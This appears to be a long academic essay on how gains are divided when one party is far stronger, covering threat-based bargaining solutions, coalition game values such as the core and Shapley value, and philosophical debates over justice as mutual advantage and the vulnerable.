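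These results assume that both parties are committed to their threats. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually somewhat implausible because carrying them out hurts the party that made them. If a strong party could seize 80 but threatens an outcome that leaves it with 50, it would lose 30 by following through, so the weak party has reason to doubt the threat. Power makes some threats more believable, since an agent that can do harm at little loss to itself and needn't fear retaliation has less reason to back down.

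Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, extends Nash's model to let the parties choose whether to commit to a threat, since commitment is in principle voluntary. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, let the parties make alternating offers, and recover the standard results only with additional assumptions. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

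Commitment can be dangerous when both parties try it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do so, they crash. Clifton warns that AI systems, or the people who control them, might similarly rush to commit themselves to threats.

### Leaving theft out of the fallback

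Gauthier's proviso would exclude what the strong party could get by seizing the tools. Each party would have nothing without the other, so they would get 50 each. A strong party that cared only about its own payoff would refuse this split, because it could seize 80.

A less demanding remedy treats the 80 as a limit instead of a starting point. The parties begin with equal shares and depart from them only as far as needed to keep the strong party from leaving. They end up at 80 and 20, which gives the weak party the whole surplus. The strong party has no reason to refuse these terms, but it would need slightly more than 80 to have a reason to accept them. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat the options of coalitions as limits in this way, although they still subtract each individual's fallback.

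### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, let threats affect the division and offer a simple way to calculate their effect. They show that any two-player game with transferable payoffs is the sum of two simpler games. If the players' payoffs are A and B, both get (A + B)/2 in the cooperative game, while in the competitive game the first gets (A − B)/2 and the second loses the same amount. The players choose the actions with the highest total payoff, split it equally, and then adjust each share by what that player would win or lose in the competitive game, which they never play. The result is called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value.

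In one example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2.

| | Second seller at airport | Second seller at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| First seller at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

Without an agreement, both sellers go to the beach, where the first earns $50 and the second $100. Together they could earn $240 if the first went to the airport. In the competitive game, both would go to the beach, where the second earns $50 more than the first. The coco value therefore gives the first seller (240 − 50)/2, or $95, and the second $145. The second pays the first $55 to go to the airport, and each earns $45 more than without the agreement.

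When both players know all the payoffs, the coco value is the same as Nash's solution with threats. Kalai and Kalai note that it also matches the versions based on the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions. In the worked case, it gives the players payoffs of 120 and −20.

The strong party would gladly accept the coco value. Kalai and Kalai prove that if players may choose whether to use an arbitrator who applies it, there is an equilibrium in which both do. No player gets less than it could guarantee by itself, but this gives little protection to a weak party that can guarantee itself only −60. They base the value on principles of efficiency, fairness and stability, and one of their axioms requires that a player who comes out ahead under every joint plan receive at least as much as the other. That may be reasonable for hot-dog sellers, but a party can also come out ahead because it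 is good at hurting people.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor, accepts the coco value's result for the hot-dog sellers but objects to the incentives it creates elsewhere. If one party gains the power to do something that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value lets the first party demand $500 to refrain. Everyone then has a reason to invent worse ways of hurting others, even if nobody intends to use them.

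Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that having more options can never reduce a player's value. Suppose one car in a game of chicken was built without a steering wheel. The other driver would sensibly swerve. If the car had a steering wheel, the other driver could reasonably insist that both take turns swerving, so the extra option would make the car's owner worse off. Similarly, someone might pay to escape harm that another party couldn't help causing, but refuse to pay a party that could choose not to cause it.

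### Leaving threats out of the fallback

Diffractor's first remedy is to use a fallback that each party would choose if negotiations failed. Each threat must be the best reply to the other's, so a party can't base its demands on harm it would rather not carry out. If destroying the home would leave the strong party even slightly worse off, it would only seize the tools. The fallback would then give the strong party 80 and the weak party 0, and the agreement would give them 90 and 10. The strong party would accept 90 if it couldn't make the weak party believe it would destroy the home, but would otherwise hold out for 120.

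This remedy excludes threats but not theft, because seizing the tools really is the strong party's best alternative. It may also fail to select a single fallback. If the strong party lost nothing by destroying the home, it would be equally willing to destroy it or leave it alone, and either outcome could serve as the fallback. Diffractor recognises that games often have many such fallbacks, some fairer than others, with no obvious way to choose among them.

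Readers of the post also pointed out that a party might benefit from changing its preferences before bargaining began. If the strong party came to enjoy destruction, for instance, destroying the home would become its best reply, and the weak party would have to pay again. Another difficulty they raised is that if the parties always reach an agreement, it is hard to know what would happen without one.

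### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. One party, chosen at random, moves first. It takes the most it can get while paying the other just enough to go along, assuming the other will do what is best for itself. The second party then offers the first that amount in return for the most productive arrangement, and keeps the rest. Each party's value is the average of what it gets under the two orders.

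In the worked case, if the strong party moves first, it can guarantee itself 80 by seizing the tools, so the weak party offers it 80 to cooperate instead and keeps 20. If the weak party moves first, it must still give the strong party 80, the most that party could get by refusing. The ROSE value is therefore 80 for the strong party and 20 for the weak party.

Threatening to destroy the home wouldn't let the strong party extract any more, because destroying it would lower both the weak party's payoff and the total by 60.

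| Rule | Strong party | Weak party | Strong party's gain over seizing 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks without theft | 50 | 50 | −30 |
| ROSE value | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Fallbacks without threats | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Coco value | 120 | −20 | 40 |

The ROSE value protects the weak party less well against conditional threats. Suppose the strong party could arrange for the home to be destroyed only if the weak party refused to hand over all 100. It would then get 100 when it moved first and 80 when it moved second, for an average of 90. The strong party still gains from the threat, but its gain is no longer proportional to the harm, and threatening twice as much destruction would add nothing.

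A strong party loses nothing and gains almost nothing by accepting the ROSE value. It would prefer the coco value if the weak party were willing to give in to threats. If the weak party had a firm policy of refusing, the strong party would get 80 whether or not it fought, so preparing the threat would be wasted effort. The ROSE value would therefore suit a strong party mainly when it expected the weak party to refuse, or when it wanted to avoid rewarding threats that someone else might later make against it.

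The ROSE value can also be worse for the weak party than the coco value. Suppose a weak seller has already collected rubber that is worth 10 to a strong buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller can only hand it over or destroy it, and the buyer can only pay. The coco value gives each of them 5, because the seller can threaten to destroy the rubber. The ROSE value does not count that threat and gives the buyer all 10. If they agree on a price before the seller collects the rubber, the seller can refuse to collect it, so the buyer must at least cover the cost of the work. Leeson's villagers had a similar reason to leave their rubber in the forest until a caravan had paid for it.

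## How coalition theory divides gains when one member is far stronger

A strong party that deals with several weak ones can choose among them, an advantage that two-party bargaining theory leaves out. Coalition theory, also called cooperative game theory, includes it by specifying what each possible group could achieve on its own. Like the two-party theory, it assumes the parties will keep any agreement they make.

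### What each group is worth

A coalition is any group of players, and its worth is the total its members can secure by themselves and share as they like. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, points out that the standard model assumes outsiders can't stop a group from getting its worth. That assumption fits a strong party that can only threaten to leave. If it can also raid or sabotage the others, the worths have to account for those threats.

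Consider one strong party and four weak ones, who can make nothing without it.

- **Case A.** The strong party owns a machine that needs one operator. It makes nothing alone and 10 with any one of the weak parties. Further operators add nothing.
- **Case B.** The strong party owns a farm. It makes 30 alone, and each weak party who joins adds 10, so all five together make 70.

### The core

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and game theorists rediscovered it in the 1950s.

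Suppose that in case A one weak party gets 1. The other four parties then share 9, but they could make 10 without it, so they would do better to drop it. The same reasoning applies to any weak party and any amount above zero, so the only division in the core gives the strong party all 10.

In case B, if a weak party gets 12, the others share 58. They could make 60 without it, so again they would drop it. A weak party can keep up to 10, however, because that is what the others would lose if it left. The core contains every division that gives each weak party between 0 and 10 and the strong party the rest, between 30 and 70. The core therefore allows a wide range of terms when the weak parties can't replace one another, but only one division when they can.

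Some games have no core, meaning that no division is stable. If any two of three equal players can take the whole prize, for example, every division leaves two players who could do better together. But when no group can make anything without one strong party, giving it everything is always stable, because the others would gain nothing by leaving and the strong party already has the whole prize. Stability is easiest to achieve when power is concentrated, so a stable division isn't necessarily fair.

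### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a different rule in 1953. When players join a group one at a time, the amount each adds to the group's worth can depend on who is already there. The rule gives each player the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders of joining, which is called its Shapley value.

The strong party is equally likely to arrive in any of the five places. In case A it adds nothing if it comes first and 10 otherwise, so its value is

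(0 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10)/5 = 8.

A weak party adds 10 only if it comes second, right after the strong party. The probability of that is 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/20, so each weak party gets 0.5.

In case B the strong party adds 30 if it comes first, 40 if it comes second, and so on:

(30 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 70)/5 = 50.

A weak party adds 10 if it arrives after the strong party, which happens half the time, so it gets 5.

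Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, does the same calculation for a landlord and landless peasants. He compares the result with a competitive wage, which equals what one more worker adds at full employment. That wage would be 0 in case A and 10 in case B. The Shapley value therefore gives workers more than competition would when they are easy to replace, and less when they aren't.

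Being replaceable hurts the weak more than their number might suggest. In case A, the Shapley value gives the strong party and a single operator 5 each. The strong party's share rises to 6.67 with two operators, 7.5 with three and 8 with four, even though the additional operators add nothing to what the coalition produces.

### The most equal stable division

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, imagine people who believe in equality but act selfishly in daily life. They would want to share everything equally, but some would leave if they could do better elsewhere, so the problem is to find the most equal division that keeps everyone in. Dutta and Ray add that a group that leaves must follow the same egalitarian rule. For example, if some members of a worker-run firm break away to start another, they must share its surplus as equally as they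 can.

They give a procedure for convex games, in which a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. Case B is convex. The procedure starts by finding the group with the highest worth per member.

| Group | Worth | Worth per member |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party alone | 30 | 30 |
| With one weak party | 40 | 20 |
| With two | 50 | 16.7 |
| With three | 60 | 15 |
| With all four | 70 | 14 |

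The strong party alone has the highest average, so it gets 30. The procedure then repeats with the remaining players, counting only what they add. Each weak party adds 10, however many are included, so each gets 10.

Dutta and Ray prove that in convex games this division is in the core and is the most equal division there, meaning that transfers from richer to poorer players could turn any other core division into it. But the strong party gets only the 30 it could have made alone, so it is indifferent between joining and refusing. The weak parties could give it a reason to join by accepting 9 each, which would leave it with 34, but the division would then no longer be the most equal one in the core.

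A strong party gains under this rule if it isn't very strong. If it could make nothing alone, the group of five would have the highest average, and everyone would get 8. If it could make 5 alone, everyone would get 9. Its gain disappears once it can make 10 alone, which is as much as each partner adds.

Case A isn't convex, because the first operator adds 10 and the second adds nothing. Dutta and Ray show that a three-player version of this game has no egalitarian division, and the same is true with five players. If the strong party left with one operator, the egalitarian rule would split the 10 equally between them. To keep the strong party from leaving, the larger group must give it more than 5. But giving it 5.1 is more equal than giving it 5.2, and 5.01 is more equal still, so no division is the most equal.

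Dutta and Ray mention a variant in which a group leaves only if all its members gain. The strong party would then stay for 5, and each weak party would get 1.25. The weak parties do much better under these terms than in the core, but the terms depend on the strong party's willingness to share equally with any partner it left with. A strong party unwilling to share equally could offer one operator 2 and keep 8.

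### Big boss games

Cases A and B are both what game theorists call big boss games. *Cooperative Games Arising from Information Sharing Situations* (Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer, 2000) gives three conditions for such games: no group can produce anything without the boss, adding members never reduces a group's worth, and removing several weak members from the full group reduces its worth by at least the sum of what each adds to it. In case A, for instance, removing one operator doesn't change the group's worth, but removing all four reduces it by 10.

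In every such game, the core allows each weak party anything from zero up to what it adds to the full group. Two other solutions, the nucleolus and the τ-value, both give it half of that maximum. (The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the strongest complaint any group could have.) The boss therefore gets 10 and each weak party nothing in case A, while in case B the boss gets 50 and each weak party 5.

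In an example from Brânzei and colleagues, a boss earns 160 for finding a monster hidden in one of eight rooms. The boss can search three rooms, so searching alone is worth 60 on average. Each of three informants knows a different fact that halves the number of possible rooms. Recruiting one informant raises the expected reward to 120, and recruiting two raises it to 160, because only two possible rooms remain.

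| Informants | Expected reward | Boss's share | Each informant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | – |
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

The boss does not need the third informant's contribution, but having a third means it can do without either one of the other two. A boss therefore has a reason to admit more weak parties than it can use, and those already admitted have a reason to keep others out.

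### When the weak bargain as one bloc

Suppose all four operators in case A form a union that bargains as a single party. The strong party and the union can each make nothing alone and 10 together. Whichever joins second adds the whole 10, so the Shapley value gives each side 5, an average of 1.25 per operator instead of 0.5. The core no longer gives everything to the strong party but allows any division of the 10, because neither side can replace the other.

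A partial union does much less. The figures below are Shapley values, with a union's share split equally among its members.

| Workers in the union | Strong party | Each member | Each worker outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | 0.5 |
| Two | 7.5 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Three | 6.67 | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Four | 5 | 1.25 | – |

Two workers who unite get less than they would separately, because together they can still fill only one job and now have one chance of being needed instead of two. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, lists this sensitivity to mergers as a defect of the Shapley value, because it gives agents a reason to split up. Case A shows that it can also give them a reason to combine, as long as at least three of the four join. The union of four is fragile, however, because a member who expects the other three to stay can raise its share from 1.25 to 1.67 by leaving, much as a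 merchant could profit by breaking an embargo. Under the core, one outsider is enough to let the strong party get all 10 again.

In case B, forming a union changes nothing under the Shapley value. The strong party still gets (30 + 70)/2, or 50, and the union gets 20, which is 5 per worker. The workers gain nothing by joining together because they weren't competing for one job. Dutta and Ray's rule is designed to promote equality among players, so its result depends heavily on who counts as a player. When the union counts as one, it and the strong party have an average worth of 35, which is more than the strong party's 30 alone. Each side gets 35, so each worker's share falls from 10 to 8.75.

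The weak can also gain by withholding some of what they supply. Shapley describes a market in which some traders have a right glove each, others have a left glove each, and a pair sells for $1. With five right gloves and four left ones, competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero. If two owners of right gloves withdrew, left gloves would outnumber right ones by four to three, and the price of left gloves would fall to zero instead. The five owners of right gloves could then share $3, or 60 cents each, compared with about 30 cents under the Shapley value and nothing under competition. One fewer pair would be sold, but Shapley thinks the threat is credible enough to raise the price. The tactic wouldn't work against a strong party that didn't need what the weak supply.

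### Mixing in equal division

Under the Shapley value, a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Hume's weaker creatures would be in this position if they had nothing to offer. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, object that such a rule would justify denying social security to the unemployed, and suggest that need or simply being a member might also entitle a player to a share.

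One remedy is to average the Shapley value with equal division. If ε is the weight on equal division, each player gets

(1 − ε) × its Shapley value + ε × (total worth/number of players).

In *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, Feys (2026) calls the effect a "guaranteed minimum" for those who can't contribute. If a sixth person who can't work joins the farm in case B, the Shapley value gives that person nothing, but setting ε to 0.3 gives them 0.3 × 70/6, or 3.5.

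Much of this comes out of the strong party's share. Among the original five in case B, it gets 50 − 36ε, which falls below the 30 it could make alone once ε exceeds 5/9. At exactly 5/9, the weak parties get 10 each, as they do under Dutta and Ray's rule. In case A, the Shapley value is already unstable, and any positive ε makes the division less stable because the strong party would gain even more by leaving with one operator.

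Other rules also favour the weak. Under the solidarity value, a player who joins a group gets the average of what all its members, including the new one, contribute to it, instead of only what the new player adds. Equal-surplus division gives each player what it could make alone and then splits the rest equally.

| Rule | Case A: strong party, each weak party | Case B: strong party, each weak party |
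|---|---|---|
| Core | 10, 0 | 30 to 70, 0 to 10 |
| Shapley value | 8, 0.5 | 50, 5 |
| Shapley value with ε = 0.25 | 6.5, 0.88 | 41, 7.25 |
| Equal-surplus division | 2, 2 | 38, 8 |
| Most equal stable division | none | 30, 10 |
| Solidarity value | 3.57, 1.61 | 24.6, 11.4 |
| Equal division | 2, 2 | 14, 14 |

In case B, a strong party that could make 30 alone would reject the solidarity value and equal division. Equal-surplus division would give it a reason to join, since every player gains 8 by joining. In case A, only the core's division would keep the strong party from looking for a better deal with a single operator.

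### A reason for the strong party, or a fair judge's verdict

Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what self-interested players will do, and the Shapley value as a recommendation about what they should get. The two differ sharply in case A. The Shapley value gives the strong party 8, but the strong party could leave with one operator, give that operator 1 and keep 9. In case B it would accept the Shapley value's 50, but only because 50 is more than 30. It would prefer 60, which is also in the core.

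The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a coalition's worth that satisfies four axioms: it distributes the whole worth, gives equal shares to players with identical contributions, gives nothing to those who contribute nothing, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of what they would receive in each. A judge with no stake in the division might find all four attractive, but a strong party that wants more than they allow can ask why it should accept them.

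Relaxing the axioms doesn't necessarily help the weak. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues replace the requirement that non-contributors get nothing with a milder one, roughly that total worth is the only feature of a game that may affect a non-contributor's share. They prove that the rules satisfying the new axioms are exactly the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division, with no limit on the weights. If ε were −0.5, the strong party in case A would get 11 and each weak party would pay 0.25. A judge needs a further principle to exclude such rules.

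One version of the axioms is closer to an argument the parties could make to each other. *The toolbox*, a chapter on economic modelling, explains that under the Shapley value any two players would lose equally if the other withdrew. In case A, the strong party would drop from 8 to 7.5 without one of the operators, and that operator would lose its 0.5 without the strong party. These equal losses don't make the two equally powerful, because 0.5 is everything the operator has but only a sixteenth of what the strong party has. The calculation also assumes that the strong party would get only 7.5 from the remaining three operators. If it could play them off against one another and get 10, losing the fourth would do it no harm.

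A judge who follows the axioms can still reach an objectionable result. The same chapter applies them to an armed robbery, in which the victim hands over half the difference between the harm the robber could do and the robber's fear of prosecution. If the harm is worth 100 to the victim and the fear 20 to the robber, the victim pays 40. If nobody can prosecute the robber, the victim pays 50. Both results satisfy the axioms, which cover only how to divide the worths, not how the players got their power.

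Dutta and Ray also doubt that the Shapley value is always fair. In one of their examples, three people must contribute a total of 9 units to provide a public good that benefits them equally. The Shapley value has each contribute 3, although one has only 2 and another has at least 7. Under Dutta and Ray's own rule, they contribute 5, 3 and 1, from richest to poorest. They call the rule a hybrid because it aims for equality within limits set by selfishness. It may also describe what selfish players would do, since Dutta and Ray report that very patient bargainers reach the same division in convex games. In case B, that would mean the weak could hold out for the full 10 each, and the strong party would still be just as content to farm alone.

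People asked to divide other people's earnings seem to compromise between contribution and equality. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) describes an experiment in which De Clippel and Rozen had outside observers divide the earnings of three players. It reports that a mixture of the Shapley value and equal shares described the observers' choices well.

Lu and Stancsics studied players with a stake in the outcome. In groups of three, one "big player" and two small ones had five minutes to divide 100 points by online chat. Nobody could earn anything without the big player. When the big player could earn 90 with only one partner, the core would give it at least 80 and the Shapley value about 63. The big player actually received about 41 on average, and equal splits were the most common result. In a separate treatment, players who contributed nothing to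 any group still received about 20 on average. An earlier experiment by Murnighan and Roth, with one indispensable player and two fully replaceable ones, produced results much closer to the Shapley value, though the indispensable player got less when the players could communicate more.

These results suggest that ideas of fairness affect what people demand as well as how they judge. But the big player always needed at least one of the other two players to earn anything, whereas the strong party in case B can turn down an equal split and still have 30.

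## Whether fair terms may reflect differences in power

In the farm example, the strong party could make 30 alone, so it has a good reason to refuse an equal split of 14 each. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the split unfair. On one view, terms can't be just if any party would do better without them. On another, a party acts unjustly if it rejects fair terms because it is strong enough to manage without them.

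### Why mutual advantage accepts unequal fallbacks

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that just rules leave every party better off than its fallback would. Take the two parties who can produce 100 together, although the strong one could seize the other's tools and produce 80 alone. The strong party would refuse an equal split, leaving the weak one with nothing. Both have a reason to accept a division that gives the strong party 85 and the weak one 15. A defender of mutual advantage can say that rules won't protect the weak if the strong have no reason to follow them.

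The view also assumes very little about people. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, who counts this as one of the view's great advantages and thinks the view explains the inequalities of actual societies unusually well. Gauthier told readers to trust the theory over any moral intuitions that conflicted with it.

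The argument about compliance is convincing about motive, but it leads to a conclusion about justice only if justice must give every self-interested party a reason to comply. Without that premise, 15 may be the most the weak party can get and still be less than it deserves.

Gauthier didn't accept every fallback, since his proviso excludes gains from theft. According to Eriksson's *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022), Vanderschraaf objects that property rights should result from the agreement, so Gauthier can't assume them beforehand. Vanderschraaf starts instead from a free-for-all in which everyone tries to gain at the others' expense. That is more consistent, but it lets the strong party's ability to seize the tools affect the terms.

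### Rawls, Barry and Scanlon

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls denies that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice. He asks which principles people would choose in an "original position", where none of them knows their own talents, wealth or strength. Nobody there can bargain with a threat, because nobody knows whether they will be making it or facing it.

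Rawls also speaks of mutual advantage, but he measures it from "a benchmark of equality" and not from what each party would actually get without an agreement, as Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Suppose the two parties would produce 100 if they shared it equally, but 130 if the strong one got 75 and the weak one 55. Both would then have more than 50, so the principle allows the inequality. On Rawls's measure, the strong party gains 25. But it could still seize 80, so accepting these terms would leave it 5 worse off than seizing what it could.

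The difference principle gives an odd result if we treat the strong party's willingness to steal as a fixed fact. When the two parties can produce only 100, the weak party can then hope for at most a little under 20, and a rule that favours the worst off seems to recommend giving the strong party the rest. G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to high pay for talented people. *Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister 2010) summarises his argument that people who accepted the difference principle wouldn't demand such pay, so paying it may be sensible, but only because they are behaving unjustly. Rawls can agree that the strong party is behaving unjustly, because he chooses principles for a society whose members comply with them, and he can accept that the weak party may be wise to take 20 without concluding that this share is fair.

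Brian Barry gave justice as mutual advantage its name and rejected it mainly because of what it allows when power is very unequal. If one side can dominate the other, a rule only has to offer the stronger side slightly more than it would get by domination. If the strong party could seize 98 of the 100, a division of 98.5 and 1.5 would benefit both sides, and the theory would allow it. Under Barry's alternative, justice as impartiality, just rules are those people could accept if none of them could use a stronger position to impose terms.

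Barry built on the work of T. M. Scanlon, who later set out his theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For Scanlon, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, one compares the objections each individual could make to a principle with those each could make to its alternatives. If the two parties divide the 100 into 90 and 10, the weak party can object that it gets so little only because the other could rob it. If they take 50 each, the strong party can object that robbery would have given it 30 more. But that objection has force only if the strong party may rob people, and the weak party could reasonably reject any principle that allowed robbery.

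The farm is a harder case because the strong party makes its 30 by working. That party might reasonably reject a principle that left it with 14, though the others could ask what entitles it to the farm. Scanlon's test therefore rules out terms based on the power to hurt people much more clearly than terms based on the power to produce things, and it gives no formula for how much productive power should count.

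Barry and Scanlon both rely on people's desire to be able to justify their conduct to others. An agent without that desire could understand the test of justifiability perfectly and ignore the result. Rawls faces the same difficulty. The people in his original position pursue their own interests without knowing who they are, but an agent that knows who it is will reason as if it didn't know only if it already cares about fairness. This counts against the three accounts of fair terms only if justice must appeal to self-interest.

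### People who cannot contribute

The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought Barry had overlooked a position between egoism and impartiality, which Gibbard attributed to Rawls. On this view, people might be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well, even when they could gain by doing otherwise. According to Lister, Barry replied that this still makes how we treat people depend on how they treat us, and so leaves out people who can't benefit anyone, such as those with severe disabilities from birth.

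This is a form of the vulnerability objection, which critics more often raise against theories of justice as mutual advantage. If the rules of justice must benefit everyone who follows them, people who add nothing to the surplus seem to have no claim to a share of it. Eriksson distinguishes vulnerable people who need more than they can contribute from those who, like Hume's weaker creatures, can't do enough damage to make others want their restraint. The objection is serious because many people think justice matters most for those who can't look after themselves.

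Lister defends reciprocity by separating people who won't contribute from people who can't. He argues that the point of sharing fairly is to establish a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses denies others that recognition, whereas a severely disabled person who can't contribute does not, and so has the same claim to the benefits of cooperation as anyone else. Other duties don't depend on reciprocity at all. Nobody may torture a captured torturer, and anyone who can easily save a drowning person must do so, even if that person wouldn't have returned the favour.

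Lister extends the idea to rich and poor countries, where he thinks the important question is whether the poor would share fairly if their positions were reversed. The Athenians at Melos said the Melians would act as Athens did if they had the same power. If that was true, Lister's view implies that Athens had no duty to share its wealth fairly with Melos, though it still had a duty not to kill or enslave the Melians. But a strong party can always make this claim, and the weak cannot disprove it until they become strong. Lister also accepts that beings wholly incapable of a sense of justice fall outside justice, and holds that we owe them only duties of humanity.

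### Vanderschraaf's Provider–Recipient game

Lister's argument assumes that people want to live as equals. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tries to answer the objection without abandoning mutual advantage. He argues that the objection presupposes a Contribution Requirement, under which only those who contribute get a share, and that a society can instead require contributions only from those able to make them. He supports this with a repeated game. Eriksson describes the fuller version of the game from Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

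1. In each round, chance makes each member a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient, and pairs providers with recipients.
2. The provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer.
3. An active recipient can accept the offer or reject it, and rejecting it destroys the whole good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything.
4. Everyone begins innocent. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty.
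5. Providers offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept offers from the innocent and reject all offers from the guilty.

The game goes on indefinitely, and its members change partners and roles. Most are inactive only some of the time, as people are when they fall ill, but Vanderschraaf also intends the inactive to represent people who are vulnerable all their lives.

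Suppose a group has one permanently inactive member for every ten who can contribute. A contributor is a provider in 55 per cent of rounds, an active recipient in 25 per cent and temporarily inactive in 20 per cent. The 55 per cent is made up of 25 per cent in which the provider meets an active recipient, 20 per cent in which it meets a temporarily inactive one and 10 per cent in which it meets a permanently inactive one. Each good is one unit, and a share of x is worth √x, so the first part of a good is worth more than an equal part added later. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

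| Providers share equally with | Each contributor | Permanently inactive member |
|---|---|---|
| Active recipients only | 0.65 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

Contributors do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with the active, because sharing with the inactive is in effect insurance. Half a good is worth 0.71 to someone who would otherwise have nothing, while the provider would gain only 0.29 by keeping it as a second half.

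The punishments keep individual providers from cheating. A provider that keeps a whole good instead of sharing it with an inactive partner gains 0.29 in that round and is guilty from then on. It can still profit in the 30 per cent of rounds when it provides for someone inactive, who can't reject its offer, but it gets nothing in the others, so its average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.30. With these numbers, a provider gains nothing overall by cheating if its discount factor is at least 0.42.

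So purely self-interested agents can keep up a practice of helping people who will never help them. Van Schoelandt separates three claims that critics might be making: that mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. A single example is enough to refute the first claim, but not the other two.

### Whether contributors would include the vulnerable

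The last row of the table illustrates Eriksson's main objection. Contributors do best if they insure only one another and exclude people who will always be inactive, whom they can usually identify, because the same goods are then shared among fewer people. The punishments could support this rule just as well if providers lost their innocence only by cheating other contributors. As the folk theorem suggests, the right punishments can sustain almost any behaviour, and Eriksson asks why self-interested agents would choose ones that force them to share with people they would gain by excluding.

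Eriksson considers several ways people who seem unable to contribute might do so, and finds that each would protect some of them and not others. Ramps and retraining would let more people work, but self-interested contributors would pay for them only if they got back more than they spent. Disabled people might contribute by being trusting, but not all of them are, and other people can be trusting too. They might offer love and care, but someone whose food depended on making a provider feel loved would be in a miserable position, especially if the provider were impossible to love. Everyone can obey the law, but contributors have no reason to reward obedience from someone who could do little harm.

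Vanderschraaf can reply that he only meant to show what self-interested agents could agree to, not what they would. Eriksson answers that agents who choose a less profitable rule for the sake of outsiders aren't acting from self-interest, so requiring contributions only from those who can make them is a moral assumption of the kind Vanderschraaf criticises in Gauthier. In *Justice & its motives* (2021), Weithman makes a related complaint about another of Vanderschraaf's conditions, which rules out agreements that people would have to renegotiate whenever the surplus grew or shrank. Weithman thinks this condition is plausible only because of prior principles, and that the desire to avoid being treated badly in return doesn't explain why anyone would care about those principles.

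In *The silver bullet* (2022), von Platz objects that the game produces concern for the vulnerable only in some situations, whereas justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every relevant situation. Defenders of mutual advantage can reply, as Van Schoelandt suggests, that this demands too much certainty from a conception of justice. That reply would be fair if failures occurred only in strange cases, but the theory fails whenever contributors can identify people they don't need, and those are the people whose claims were in dispute.

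Sugden accepts that helping the vulnerable can be a stable convention but denies that it is mutually advantageous. Two farmers who each need help with the harvest might reach an understanding, but a self-interested person would never reach one with somebody who couldn't help in return. He thinks it more likely that people extend an existing practice out of humanity. They start with the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, and easily reinterpret it to exempt anyone else who can't. Sugden doesn't see why it should matter whether the new rule also counts as justice.

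The most accurate account of the game seems to be that self-interest can maintain a generous rule once people have adopted it, but something else has to explain why they adopted that rule instead of the more profitable one. Vanderschraaf's own worry about his theory supports this reading. He says that without a Contribution Requirement, the theory may be too inclusive and extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals. If the rule could protect almost anyone, self-interest doesn't determine whom it protects.

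Eriksson finds the game more promising as an explanation of how people came to have their intuitions about sharing. Early human groups may have gained so much from helping members who fell ill that working out who would never recover wasn't worth the effort. An agent that could easily tell who would recover would not have a similar reason to help everyone.

### A provider that will never be vulnerable

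Vanderschraaf also examines a case less favourable to sharing, in which a provider meets only inactive recipients. According to Eriksson, the provider still gains from a rule of sharing with everyone if it is itself inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. Square-root payoffs give the same figure if the agent is always either a provider or inactive. Universal sharing gives it 0.7071 in every round. Without sharing, it gets 1 as a provider and 0 when inactive, which averages 1 − a if it is inactive for a fraction a of the time. This average is below 0.7071 when a is above 0.2929.

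A provider that is never inactive averages 0.71 by sharing and 1 by keeping everything, so it has no use for the insurance. Others might still force it to share. Suppose it meets active recipients in 70 per cent of rounds and inactive ones in the rest. If it cheats the inactive recipients and the active ones respond by destroying its goods, its average falls to 0.30, the same as an ordinary cheat's. A patient provider would therefore share with everyone.

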